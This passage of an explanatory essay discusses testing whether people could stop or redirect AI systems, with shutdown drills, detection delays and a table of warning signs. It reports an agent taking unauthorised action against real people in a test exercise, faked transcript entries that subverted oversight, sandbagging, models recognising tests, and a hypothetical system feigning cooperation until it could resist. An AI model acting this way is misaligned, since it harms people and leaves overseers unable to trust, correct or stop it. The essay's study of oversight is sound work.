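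Even with these signs, people may still be able to take their decisions back. Someone who lets Claude write a difficult message can write the next one herself, at least until she loses the confidence or habit.

### Could anyone stop it?

The most direct way to find out whether people can regain control of a system is to have them try. Testers would identify the people responsible for the system, then measure how quickly they could stop or redirect it and what would be lost by doing so. Hospitals similarly test their backup generators before they need them.

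Such a test should time how long staff take to notice a problem, as well as how long they take to contain it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour does not include the time before anyone noticed.

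The time it takes to notice a faulty agent can matter much more than the time it takes to stop it. If an agent does $10,000 of damage an hour, goes unnoticed for nine days and then takes an hour to stop, the damage totals $2.17 million. An instant off switch would save only $10,000 of that. A test that began with someone announcing a fault would not measure how long people take to notice one, so an outsider should introduce the fault without warning.

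The institute could also stop its agents with little disruption because nobody relied on them. The purchasing manager might switch off her agent in five minutes and find that her staff can place 500 of the day's 600 most urgent orders by telephone. Two years later, after the experienced buyers have left, she can still switch it off in five minutes, but the staff can place only 50. She has the same formal right and the same off switch, but using them would now disrupt purchasing much more. Repeating this shutdown test every year would reveal the change before an emergency did.

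Redirecting a system can be harder than stopping it. An AI company that finds a fault in its newest model can return to an older one, but the fault may have come from an earlier model that helped build several later generations. The test should then cover how far back the company would have to go and whether its staff could continue the research from there.

Who takes the test also matters. In the concentration account, a ruler might pass easily because his machines obey him, so it would be more important to test whether a court or legislature could stop them without his consent. In the displacement account, one company might be able to stop its agents but go out of business if it did, so the test would have to include its competitors. In the takeover account, a system might cooperate with every drill and resist only when it expected to win. Testers could make the drill harder by running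 a copy in a secure setting and instructing it to resist, but this would still not show how the original would behave.

The table below lists signs for each account. An asterisk marks a sign inferred from the accounts rather than taken from a published proposal.

| Sign | Account that expects it | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up | Takeover and concentration, though lasting control allows it | About twice the old pace at Anthropic, according to METR | It measures speed, not control |
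| People check AI's work less closely | Takeover and displacement | Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often | Better work needs fewer corrections |
| More errors escape review | Takeover and displacement | An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents at Anthropic | Nobody can directly count faults that nobody finds |
| AI systems subvert oversight | Takeover | About 7% of the transcripts examined after the July attack contained faked entries | Better monitoring finds more cases |
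| Computing takes a larger share of research spending | Displacement and concentration | Anthropic has published a related measure, its allocation of computing power | A larger training run has the same effect |
| Labour's share of national income falls | Displacement | About 60% in the United States | People can keep their pay while losing influence |
| Conversations with AI distort people's judgement | Displacement | Severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations | Potential harm may not become actual harm |
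| Leaders need fewer people to use force* | Concentration | Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes | The human may have no time to judge |
| New models arrive before outsiders can assess the old ones* | Takeover and concentration | A new Claude model followed METR's eleven-week study by four days | Some new models differ little from the last |
| Stopping a system becomes slower or more costly* | All three accounts of lost control | AISI contained its agents about an hour after discovery | Nobody depended on those agents |

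### Hidden, distorted and late readings

Most of these readings depend on information from the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies that make it. According to Zinner, the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its 10 November announcement on expectations about such models, so outsiders cannot properly check whether the announcement was right.

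Companies may also control whether an outside review is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and asked only for changes that left the conclusions intact. But readers cannot tell from a published review how many others a company has blocked, so reviewers need at least the right to disclose a veto.

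When measures carry consequences, companies also have a reason to distort them. A company might understate automation to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to impress investors. If it has to report every case of subverted oversight, it can lower the number by monitoring less. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the figures and run standardised surveys. They also want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, so that companies do not have to reveal trade secrets to rivals.

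Systems may hide what they can do. The House of Lords Library describes "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately does badly on a test to conceal an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that they may recognise tests more often. Such a model could do well on tests for misalignment and badly on tests for dangerous skills. Several reassuring results would then be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement would be little extra evidence that the model is safe.

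Even accurate measurements can arrive too late. Suppose the pace of research doubles every six months and a measurement takes three months to collect and publish. By the time the published pace has doubled, the true pace is already about 2.8 times the original. If the pace doubled every month instead, the true pace would be sixteen times the original, and a threshold based on published measurements would give almost no warning. A company could act earlier on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows, but it would sometimes act when no acceleration was coming. Regular drills let people find out before an emergency whether they can stop a system.
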